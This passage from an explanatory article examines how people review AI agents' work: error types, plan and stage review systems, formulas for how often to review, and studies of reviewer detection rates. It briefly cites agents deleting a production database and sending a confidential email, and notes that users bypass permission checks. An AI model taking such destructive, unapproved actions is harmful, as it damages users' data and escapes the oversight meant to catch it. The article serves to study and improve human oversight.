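| Drift: the work moves away from a stated goal, plan or policy | The analysis turns to productivity because more data exist | 36 | Stage, compared with the plan |
| Cascade: one error influences several later events | A faulty inclusion rule distorts the sample, the analysis and the advice | 23 | Plan or an early stage |
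| External impact: restoring the agent's own files doesn't undo the damage | The confidential email | 0 | Action |

The last column is an inference, because the study recorded whether human review would have reached an error but not which unit the person would have had to look at. The study estimated that human review would have reached an error in 31 of the 95 runs, compared with 70 for a separate AI judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored. Both estimates come from the records, because nobody re-ran the tasks with the reviews in place. A person who received the same evidence as the AI judge might reach errors in more than 31 runs.

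If an agent screens 200 papers and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. Approving each decision separately would mean 200 requests to the reviewer. A reviewer who sees the whole list can compare similar papers and notice when the agent accepted one and rejected the other.

Contamination was by far the most common pattern. Agents or their software responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the next action changed but the underlying false assumption remained. A reviewer who rejects a misleading chart should therefore check that the agent also corrects the table it is based on.

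Some errors take longer to surface than others. Fabricated facts typically showed up in the failing output after five steps and misread information after 8.5, though the second figure comes from only ten runs. Misread information includes numbers copied from the wrong column, so the longer delay is another reason to check extracted data before the agent uses them.

An error may make new errors more likely, which would make a cascade worse than simple reuse of the first error. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's earlier outputs, and its later outputs became less accurate. If agents in real use behave the same way, the flat 5% error rate per stage is too low once an error has occurred.

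Drift in this table happens within one run. A gradual decline over many reports is a different problem and calls for comparisons between reports.

The zero for external impact reflects the choice of tasks. The runs came from question answering and programming in closed test environments, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. The deleted PocketOS database shows that such damage happens in real use.

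Sending a stage back won't always be enough. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a rule for when to stop, so restoring the agent to an earlier point would have led it to repeat the fault. If the screened list is wrong because the inclusion rule is wrong, the reviewer has to change the rule. Tracing a fault back to its source can be difficult, especially for someone who sees only the finished work, since 44 runs lacked some of the links needed for a diagnosis.

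### Systems with plan and stage review

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines plan review with approval of risky actions. The agent first proposes a plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the plan or ask for another, and the agent starts only after the user accepts it. This process is called co-planning.

The developers label each type of action as never irreversible (such as scrolling a page), always irreversible (uploading a file) or possibly irreversible (clicking a button). The agent performs never-irreversible actions freely and asks the user about always-irreversible ones. For possibly irreversible actions, a language model decides whether to ask.

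Twelve people tried the system for an hour each, running three web tasks at once. They gave it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, though only 41.7% said they would like to use it frequently. They often edited plans before the agent started, mostly to add personal preferences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Some checked the results more carefully than others. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and trusted the answer anyway.

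A second test replaced the person with a simulated user, a language model that had access to a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent's accuracy on 162 questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, and it asked for help on only 10% of them. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of cases, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from plan review.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a system that lets researchers review an agent's work at each stage. Users see the agent's plan as a list of steps in their own project document. They can edit a step, assign it to themselves or the agent, and run the steps one at a time or all together. If they correct a step's output, for example by adding a paper the agent missed, the later steps use the corrected version.

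Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, with the same underlying agent, to work on open questions from their own projects. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, the researchers edited 28 of 86 plan steps and deleted about one in six of the items the agent returned, such as papers and topics. They spent 15% of the Cocoa session correcting outputs, compared with 3% of the chat session, and less time just looking at outputs than they did with chat.

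Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. In the laboratory they had handed most steps to the agent, partly out of curiosity. During the week they did more of the steps themselves, especially close reading and deciding the direction of the research. One researcher often did the last step because it involved the project's new idea, which they didn't trust the agent with.

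Both studies show that people can use plan and stage review without much trouble and like the control it gives them. Neither study planted errors in the work or measured how many errors people miss. The agents also ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so today's agents probably need different corrections.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, while noting that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Another explanation is that plans more often need changing. The rejection rate mixes the two:

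rejection rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f,

where b is the share of items that need changing, d is the chance that the reviewer rejects one of those, and f is the chance that they reject an item that was fine. Suppose f is zero. A 39% rejection rate could then mean that 39% of plans need changing and users notice every one, or that 78% need changing and users notice half. The 3% for commands is just as ambiguous.

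The gap could arise even if users reviewed plans and commands with equal care. A plan bundles many decisions, and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. If users objected independently to each step of a 16-step plan 3% of the time, the rate at which they refuse commands, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39% of plans. Real plans vary in length, so the exact match is a coincidence, but bundling alone can produce a gap of this size.

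The Magentic-UI and Cocoa studies also support the second explanation. Many of the edits people made were about what they wanted, and an agent can write a sensible plan without knowing that. Seeing early results also gave Cocoa users new ideas about what to look for.

The best direct test of how well people judge plans had discouraging results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 online participants an agent that carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some participants could edit the plans and others could not, and some in each group could intervene while the agent carried them out. The original plans were flawed for three tasks and sound for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

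Among participants who could only read the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the sound ones, so on average their distrust did not indicate which plans were flawed. Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, because one of the three flawed plans still led to the right result in more than 70% of runs. Another packed two actions into one step, which made the agent skip a transaction. It never led to the right result unless someone edited it, yet at least 80% of these participants trusted it.

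Letting participants edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Average plan quality, which the researchers rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. The plan with the skipped transaction got better, but all three sound plans got worse.

Like Anthropic's 1,053 testers, these participants were doing assigned tasks and may have been less careful than usual. A client who reads a plan for their own report also knows what they want from it. Still, the evidence supports plan review mainly as a way to find out what the user wants. The 39% rejection rate isn't good evidence that people find technical flaws in plans. A team that relies on reviewers to find such flaws should measure how often they do, by planting flaws in some plans, such as an unsuitable inclusion rule.

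### When to review stages and when to combine units

Stages are practical to review because each one ends in something a person can compare with a source or a request, and because there are few of them. Reviewing ten deliverables interrupts a person far less than reviewing 300 actions. A review at the end of a stage can also catch an error before the agent builds on it. Some Cocoa users ran their plans one step at a time for that reason, checking the list of papers first so they wouldn't have to run the later steps twice. Others ran everything at once and corrected it afterwards because they didn't want to wait.

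Zhou and colleagues compared checking an agent's work during a task with checking it only once at the end. In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, and each person tried both arrangements. People finished 13.5% sooner on average with intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The tasks had clear right and wrong answers, and a mathematical model set the timing of the checks, so a team that schedules reviews by habit may save less time. The main results measure time and preference, and don't show whether intermediate checks help people catch more errors in ambiguous work, such as a list of screened papers.

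The main objection to stage review is that a deliverable may not show how the agent produced it. An agent might fill a gap in the extracted data with a plausible guess, and the table would still look complete. An evidence packet would make such guesses easier to find. When the method matters as much as the result, as in the analysis stage, the reviewer should also read some of the code or the action log.

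Approving the plan doesn't replace reviewing the agent's choices as it works. In one task in the study by He and colleagues, the plan was sound, but the agent often selected a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the right result in about 6% of runs when it worked alone and 23% when participants could intervene. Seeing the agent's choice helped, but most participants still didn't correct the wrong one.

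Irreversible actions need separate approval beforehand, because a review at the end of the stage comes too late. At the 0.8% rate that Anthropic estimated for its public interface, an agent that takes 300 actions per report would take two or three irreversible ones. If each approval takes two minutes, this adds about five minutes to the 80 for the four chosen reviews. The total of about 85 minutes is still well below the 150 minutes that close supervision takes.

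If the agent asks permission for everything else too, people could switch the requests off. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule by June 2026 that lets some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Reviewing actions then covers only part of the work, and the user may not remember which part.

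Not every task needs all four units of review. Checking the finished work is usually enough if the task is short, its effects are easy to undo and someone can test everything that matters in the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that some experienced developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. That assumption can lead them to miss defects the tests don't detect. A longer task justifies plan review when the request leaves room for interpretation, and stage review when later work depends on an early deliverable. Approval before an irreversible action is worth requiring even in a short task, since sending one email can do more harm than producing a bad report.

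## How often to review: balancing checks against rework

Reviewing every stage of a ten-stage report takes ten reviews, and the team finds no mistakes in most of them. If the team reviews only the finished report, the agent may have to redo everything it built on an early mistake. An interval between these extremes minimizes the total effort spent on reviews and rework. A short formula gives a first estimate of that interval, but its most important input, the agent's error rate, is hard to determine.

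### The square-root rule

Let c be the cost of one review, e the error rate per stage, r the cost of redoing one stage, and d (now) the number of stages between reviews. Each review covers d stages, so reviewing costs c/d per stage. An error is about equally likely to occur anywhere between two reviews, so on average the agent has to redo about d/2 stages when the reviewer finds it. A stage introduces an error with probability e, so the expected rework is e × r × d/2 per stage. The total cost per stage is

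c/d + e r d/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

d = √(2c / (e r)).

Strictly, the average is (d + 1)/2 stages, because the agent also has to redo the faulty stage. The extra half stage is the same for every interval, so it doesn't affect the choice of interval.

For the research report, suppose a review takes 10 minutes and redoing a stage takes 30. With an error rate of 5%, the best interval is √(20/1.5) ≈ 3.7 stages. Ten stages don't divide evenly into intervals of 3.7, so it helps to compare whole numbers of equally spaced reviews.

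| Reviews per report | Stages per interval | Reviewing (minutes) | Expected rework (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 8 | 108 |

Three reviews minimize the total time spent on reviews and rework, but two or four add less than four minutes. In general, an interval twice or half as long as the best one increases that time by only 25%, so a rough estimate of the error rate is enough to set a schedule.

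Because of the square root, the best interval also changes more slowly than the error rate. If the error rate falls by three quarters, from 5% to 1.25%, the best interval only doubles, to 7.3 stages, so the team should drop about half of its reviews rather than three quarters.

Only the fixed part of the time spent on a review belongs in c. Reading three deliverables takes about three times as long as reading one, so reading time per stage is about the same however the team groups the stages. A longer interval saves time by reducing the number of interruptions, each of which adds fixed time, such as the 10 minutes a reviewer needs to get back into their own work. If reviews took no fixed time, the team should review every stage.

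The team also has to judge how heavily to count rework time, because it combines the agent's time with people's. If the reviewer can do other work while the agent redoes a stage, a team might count those 30 minutes as only 3 minutes of reviewer time. The best interval would then be 11.5 stages, so the team should review only the finished report. If a client is waiting for the report, even counting the full 30 minutes may be too little.

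### When reviewers miss errors

So far, every review finds every error. Now let q be the detection probability, and suppose that a missed error has the same chance of being found at each later review. On average it takes 1/q reviews to find the error. The first comes about d/2 stages after the error, and each miss adds another d stages, so the expected rework covers d(1/q − 1/2) stages. The best interval becomes

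d = √(c / (e r (1/q − 1/2))).

With q = 1, this is the original rule. With q = 0.5, the best interval for the research report falls from 3.7 stages to about 2.1, and the minimum time for review and rework rises from 5.5 to 9.5 minutes per stage. With q = 0.2, the best interval is 1.2 stages. Measured human detection rates vary widely with the task, so correcting for them can matter as much as the error rate.

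The correction assumes that misses are independent. Suppose instead that reviewers always find the same half of the errors because the evidence they receive doesn't show the rest. Average detection is still 50%, but finding the hidden errors would take better evidence, not more reviews. Only the visible errors count towards avoidable rework, so the best interval is √(2c/(0.5 e r)) ≈ 5.2 stages. The same detection rate can therefore justify reviewing more or less often, depending on why reviewers miss errors. Anthropic's testers were especially bad at catching the commands that the automated check had also missed, which suggests that misses are not fully independent.

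The formula also assumes that the task is long enough for someone to find every error eventually, and it treats errors left in the finished work as harmless. Neither assumption suits the end of a ten-stage report. Suppose there are five equally spaced reviews, each with a 50% chance of catching each error it examines, and repairs introduce no new errors. If every review re-examines all the earlier work, about 9% of reports still go out with a serious error. If each review covers only the two newest stages, 22% do.

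If an escaped error takes 20 hours to fix, even a 9% chance of one adds an expected 108 minutes per report, more than the 95 minutes of reviewing and rework in the formula. More frequent reviews in the middle won't help much with errors in the last two stages, which have only one chance of being caught. The team should base the thoroughness of the final review on how much harm an escaped error would do, and use the square-root rule for the reviews before it.

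### The same rule in computing

Engineers face the same trade-off in long computations that may crash. The computer periodically saves its state, which is called checkpointing, and restarts from the last save after a crash. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a crash. J. W. Young published the square-root formula for the best time between saves in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. In their setting, c is the time a save takes and 1/e is the average time between crashes.

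*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AI agents. In its model, a check shows that a segment contains an error but not where, so the agent redoes the whole segment. For small error rates, the best interval is then about √(c/(e r)), without the 2. The exact formula gives 2.4 stages for the research report, compared with 3.7 when the reviewer can locate the faulty stage. Evidence that helps reviewers locate errors therefore also allows longer intervals between checks.

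The researchers tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got 4.9% of the steps wrong, almost the same rate as in the research report. A program checked the segments without error, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the intervals tested, those that required the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, as the formula had predicted.

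A second test used a selection rule fixed in advance, which chose a check every four steps. Of the policies that met the 90% reliability target on 100 new chains, this one used the fewest model calls. One chain failed, and the average number of calls matched the forecast of 25.2. The forecasts were accurate even though errors were unevenly spread, with some points in the chains much harder than others. The tests confirm the calculation of model calls for automated checks, but they involved no human reviewers.

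### A model that includes diagnosis

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to work out where it began. Zhou and colleagues include this step in their model, which follows the cycle they had seen in people supervising agents: the person confirms the current result, diagnoses the first mistake since the last verified step, corrects it, and has the agent redo the work from there.

Each step in the model has its own probability of success. Once a step fails, everything after it counts as wrong until somebody fixes it. Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. Write V(i) for the expected remaining time from step i under the best schedule. The expected time with the next check at j is

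T(i, j) = time to confirm at j
+ P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
+ the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error is at m) × [time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m−1)].

V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible j. The last term is V(m−1), not V(j), because the redone steps may go wrong again and still need checking. A check always follows the final step, so V is zero there. The algorithm works backwards from that point, a method known as dynamic programming. It can leave out the correction time, because somebody has to correct each error under any schedule. It also leaves out the time the agent takes to do the steps the first time.

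Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Suppose the first check comes after step 2. There are three possibilities:

- Both steps are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The remaining time is V(2) = 3.22.
- Step 1 is wrong, with probability 0.30. Diagnosing one step and redoing two takes three units, and the person is back at the start.
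- Step 2 is the first error, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Diagnosing two steps and redoing one also takes three units, and step 1 now counts as verified, with V(1) = 5.48.

Adding one unit for the check itself gives

V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48),

so V(0) ≈ 7.5. A first check after step 1 would give 7.8, and one after step 3 would give 8.0. If steps 1 and 2 are right, the best next check is after step 5. The whole schedule therefore has two checks, one after the two unreliable steps and one after the three more reliable ones. Checking every step would take 9.0 units and checking only at the end 9.7.

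The paper's description of this schedule is confusing. It puts the next check at step 2 from state 1, step 3 from state 2 and step 5 from state 3, which sounds like three checks in a row. These pairs agree with the recursion if the state number means the next step to carry out, rather than the last step verified. The check at step 3 then applies only if the first check finds an error at step 2.

Unlike the square-root rule, the recursion handles steps with different error rates and time requirements, which can make unequal gaps worthwhile, and accounts for where the task ends. It still assumes that the person judges correctly at every check and that the task has a clear right answer. For a long task with uniform steps, the two methods should give similar intervals, as long as r in the square-root rule includes the time to both diagnose and redo a step.

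### How much time the checks saved

Zhou and colleagues tested this model's schedules in an experiment with 48 people. Intermediate checks on these schedules cut the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, compared with a single check at the end. The time fell by 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the cooking game.

Almost all of the benefit came from catching early mistakes, where intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time. The checks saved about 2% for mistakes in the middle and added 4.5% for late ones. The late result makes sense because a late mistake leaves little to redo, and the earlier checks have already taken time without finding anything.

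These averages probably overstate the saving in ordinary use, because every run compared contained a planted error. With the success rates in the model, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and intermediate checks can only slow those down. Some real runs would contain several errors, which could increase the saving.

Most of the time saved was also waiting time. Intermediate checks reduced the time spent redoing work by 22% and diagnosing mistakes by 17%, but diagnosis took only about 22 seconds on average, so the 17% reduction saved about four seconds. Participants also spent more time confirming results. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs would therefore gain much less than 13.54%, and might lose time. However, participants said that searching a whole run for a mistake left them confused about where to look, and the time measurements don't capture that confusion.

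Each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, since people only had to consider the latest steps. So at least part of the time a review takes depends on how many steps it covers. A team that puts the full length of a typical review into the square-root rule will get an interval that is too long.

The per-step success rates deserve the most scrutiny. Zhou and colleagues used 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for the cooking game, based on trial runs with agents available in 2025. At these rates, about a third of runs finish without an error. When they varied the rate in a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule for rates of 70% or below had a check after nearly every step, while the best schedule for 99% had a single check at the end. Whether intermediate checks still save time therefore depends on how reliable agents have become.

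### From time horizons to error rates

One way to update the error rate is to calculate it from METR's time horizons. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure in every minute of the task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. If so, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a horizon of h hours completes a t-hour task with probability 2^(−t/h), so a stage that would take a person one hour has an error rate of 1 − 2^(−1/h).

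Horizons have grown quickly enough to change the review schedule within a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours in January 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12. By late 2026, leading models had horizons of about a working week. The table applies the half-life rule to one-hour stages, with the same 10-minute reviews and 30-minute rework as before.

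| 50% time horizon | Error rate per one-hour stage | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 12.9% | 2.3 stages |
| 12 hours | 5.6% | 3.4 stages |
| 40 hours | 1.7% | 6.2 stages |
| 80 hours | 0.9% | 8.8 stages |

Each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the error rate and lengthens the best interval between reviews by about 41%. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the interval will double about every seven months. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would still have a 5% error rate on stages that take a person three hours, so the running example describes a current agent working on fairly large stages.

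The horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test had too few hard tasks left. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because the best review interval varies with the square root of the horizon, a factor of 2.3 changes it by a factor of only about 1.5.

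A larger problem is that ordinary work differs from METR's software tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a nominal 40-hour horizon were really 1/33 as long, a one-hour stage would fail 44% of the time, and the team should review nearly every stage.

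That comparison mixes different kinds of tasks and measurements, so 33 isn't a correction factor for any particular agent. But it shows why a published horizon can't replace a count of the agent's errors on the team's own work. The team can use the horizon to set a starting value for the error rate, then update it from experience.

### Does the error rate change during a task?

Agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's half-life rule predicts. The rule assumes a constant hazard, which implies that a model's 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's horizons, found that the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter.

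In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that the hazard is constant. The Weibull distribution, which is more flexible, fitted the data better. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

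For a one-hour stage and a 40-hour horizon, k = 0.6 raises the error rate from 1.7% to 7.3% and shortens the best interval from 6.2 stages to 3.0. A log-logistic curve fits the data about as well but gives very different results for short tasks. Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Review schedules depend on this part of the curve because each stage is a short task that the agent usually gets right.

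A value of k = 0.6 doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a report. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't show this, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all reports have an error rate of 1% per stage and the other half 9%. The average at stage one is 5%. By stage ten, most of the reports that are still free of errors are easy ones, so the average among the error-free reports has fallen to 3.6%, even though the rate hasn't changed in any report.

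Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If an agent that succeeds once nearly always succeeds again, the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Ruiqi Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls as a task proceeds. For many of the strongest models, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard instead. That result disappeared in the newer data when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times. The result also depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

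Ruiqi Zhao's experiments showed that this assumption can fail. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple calculations. Zhao ran each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. The same effect appeared in three further experiments, including one with a different model. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in one model and about half in the other.

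When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct value from step 24, its error rate fell back to about the level of the short task. A review may lower an agent's error rate in the same way if the agent then continues from the approved deliverable with a fresh, shorter record. Reviews would then prevent some errors as well as catch them, which would justify reviewing more often than the square-root rule gives. The evidence is limited to two small models doing calculations, so a team would need to test this on its own agent.

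Two other findings suggest that the rate is not constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in an agent's record make further mistakes more likely. It estimates that 20% to 48% of the failures reviewed on three agent tests resembled this pattern, but cautions that judging individual steps is subjective. After a rejection, removing the faulty work from the agent's record is therefore probably safer than adding a correction below it.

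*ASIWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can survive in a simulated world. Most agents eventually recovered from errors that produced an explicit warning. They did worse when nothing prompted them, and they tended to forget small final steps after a long main loop. The citation check in the research report is a small final step, and an agent that skips it gets no error message, so the check could have a much higher error rate than cleaning or charts.

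None of this yields a rate that could replace the constant 5% for every task. The rate may fall, rise or jump at particular stages, and METR's curves aren't enough to determine which. If a team has no stage-by-stage record yet, a constant rate remains a reasonable first guess, and moderate errors in that guess matter little because the cost curve is flat near its minimum.

### Sheridan's sampling problem

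*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for choosing the time between looks when a person monitors a process and resets its controls after each look. Before looking, the supervisor works out how much the new information would improve their decision, averaged over everything they might see, and weighs this against the drawbacks of looking. The supervisor's information goes out of date gradually, whereas an agent's error may appear suddenly, but in both cases the harm from not looking grows with the interval.

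People don't solve this problem well by intuition. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked participants to predict a randomly fluctuating signal, penalizing them both for each sample they took and for inaccurate predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when these were best. The task was far simpler than supervising an agent, so this bias may not carry over.

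Participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues made a different mistake. They judged tasks by how hard the work would be for a person, so they wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart. But shopping had the highest error rate per step of the three tasks, at 12.5%, and participants were frustrated when the agent got it wrong.

Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what each participant would have had to believe for their choices to be nearly optimal. A team can do the same with its own schedule. With 10-minute reviews and 30-minute rework, reviewing every stage takes less time overall than reviewing every second stage only if the error rate is above about 33%, or if it is 5% and reviewers catch only about a quarter of errors at each review. A team that reviews every stage but believes neither is either reviewing too often or worrying about something the rule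 leaves out, such as the harm from an error that reaches the client.

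## Where in the task to place reviews: early, evenly or late

A team that plans three reviews for the ten-stage research report could hold them after stages 1, 2 and 3, spread them out, or save them for the end. The square-root rule always spaces reviews evenly because it treats every point in the task alike, so it can't show whether another placement would be better. A newer model supports reviewing earlier, but in fewer cases than it first appears to.

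### A model with a growing draft

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that builds a deliverable in stages without knowing everything its user wants. At each review, the user reads the whole draft so far and gives feedback, and the agent revises the draft and continues. The number of reviews is fixed. The problem is to choose the review stages s₁ < s₂ < s₃ and so on that minimize

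J = Σ E(wₜ − zₜ)² + Σ c(sₖ).

The first sum runs over all stages. Here wₜ stands for what the agent finally delivers at stage t and zₜ for what the user wanted there, both reduced to a single number, so the squared difference measures how far the work misses the user's intent. The second sum adds up the cost c(s) of each review. Five assumptions make the problem solvable:

- What the user wants at later stages doesn't depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts.
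- The expected squared error of a new draft depends only on r, the number of stages since the last review or the start. Call it ρ(r).
- ρ(r) grows with r.
- Review reduces the error of a stage to a fixed fraction κ, the revision factor.
- A review costs more the later it comes, because there is more to read.

With three reviews, let d₀ be the number of stages up to the first review, d₁ and d₂ the gaps between reviews, and d₃ the number of stages after the last one. A gap of d stages that ends in a review adds κ(ρ(1) + … + ρ(d)) to the loss J. The final gap adds ρ(1) + … + ρ(d₃), without the factor κ, because nobody reviews those stages.

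Luo and Ding prove that in every optimal schedule, each gap between reviews is at least as long as the one before it (d₀ ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂, and likewise for any number of reviews). This does not apply to the final, unreviewed gap.

Any schedule in which a gap between reviews is followed by a shorter one can be improved by swapping the two gaps. Suppose a gap of five stages comes before a gap of two. Swapping them leaves the total error unchanged, since the same two lengths still occur, but the review between them comes three stages earlier and takes less reading.

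The swap reduces only the effort of reading. If that effort is negligible, the reviewed gaps in the best schedule differ by at most one stage. So growing error on its own leads to nearly even spacing, and only the growing draft moves reviews towards the start. In the model, an early mistake is no more harmful than a late one.

At the other extreme, all K reviews of a T-stage task belong at the very beginning when delaying a review by one stage always adds more than ρ(T − K) − κρ(2) to its cost.

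### Working out a schedule by hand

To get an exact schedule, Luo and Ding assume that the error grows by σ² at each stage, so ρ(r) = σ²r, and that a review after stage s costs λs. The schedule then depends only on κ and the cost ratio η = λ/σ².

The algorithm starts with one stage in each reviewed gap and none after the last review. It then assigns the remaining stages one at a time, always to the gap where an extra stage adds least to the loss. Lengthening a gap from d to d + 1 stages adds κ(d + 1) + ηm for a reviewed gap, where m is the number of reviews this delays, and d + 1 for the final gap.

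Ten stages with three reviews leave seven stages to distribute among the gaps. For κ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the table shows what an extra stage would add in each gap.

| Step | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Final gap | Stage goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Final |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Third |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | Second |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | First |
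| 5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | Third |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Second |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Final |

The gaps are 2, 3, 3 and 2 stages, so the reviews come after stages 2, 5 and 8. In the research report, these stages are the source search, cleaning and the draft.

With κ = 0.3 and η = 0.85, reviews correct more but reading takes much more effort. The seven stages go, in order, to the final, third, third, final, third, second and third gaps. The gaps are then 1, 2, 5 and 2 stages long, so the reviews come after stages 1 (the plan), 3 (screening) and 8 (the draft).

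The two schedules look different, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. With the second set of values, reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 give a loss of 20.3 (in units of σ²), only 7% more than the best possible 18.9. Bunching the reviews is much worse. The loss is 34.0 if they come after stages 1, 2 and 3, and 30.4 if they come after stages 7, 8 and 9.

The result for reviews that take a lot of effort assumes a fixed number of reviews. With three reviews in ten stages, it is best to hold them all at the start once η exceeds 7 − 2κ, which is 6 when κ = 0.5. At η = 7, that schedule has a loss of 71.5, compared with 55 for no reviews and 51.5 for a single review after stage 2. A team that finds reading this much effort would do better to reduce the number of reviews before deciding where to put them.

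### Two experiments with simulated reviewers

Luo and Ding compared six schedules on two tasks. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 papers from a machine-learning conference, one paragraph per stage, knowing only each paper's title and abstract. In the other, it built ten web pages section by section from short prompts. Language models also served as the reviewer and the judge. The reviewer, unlike the agent, saw the paper's real related-work section or the full design brief. The judge gave scores from 1 to 10, rating the text on coverage and factual accuracy and the pages on fit with the brief and visual hierarchy.

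| Reviews after stages | Text: tokens read | Text: quality | Pages: cost | Pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

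Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

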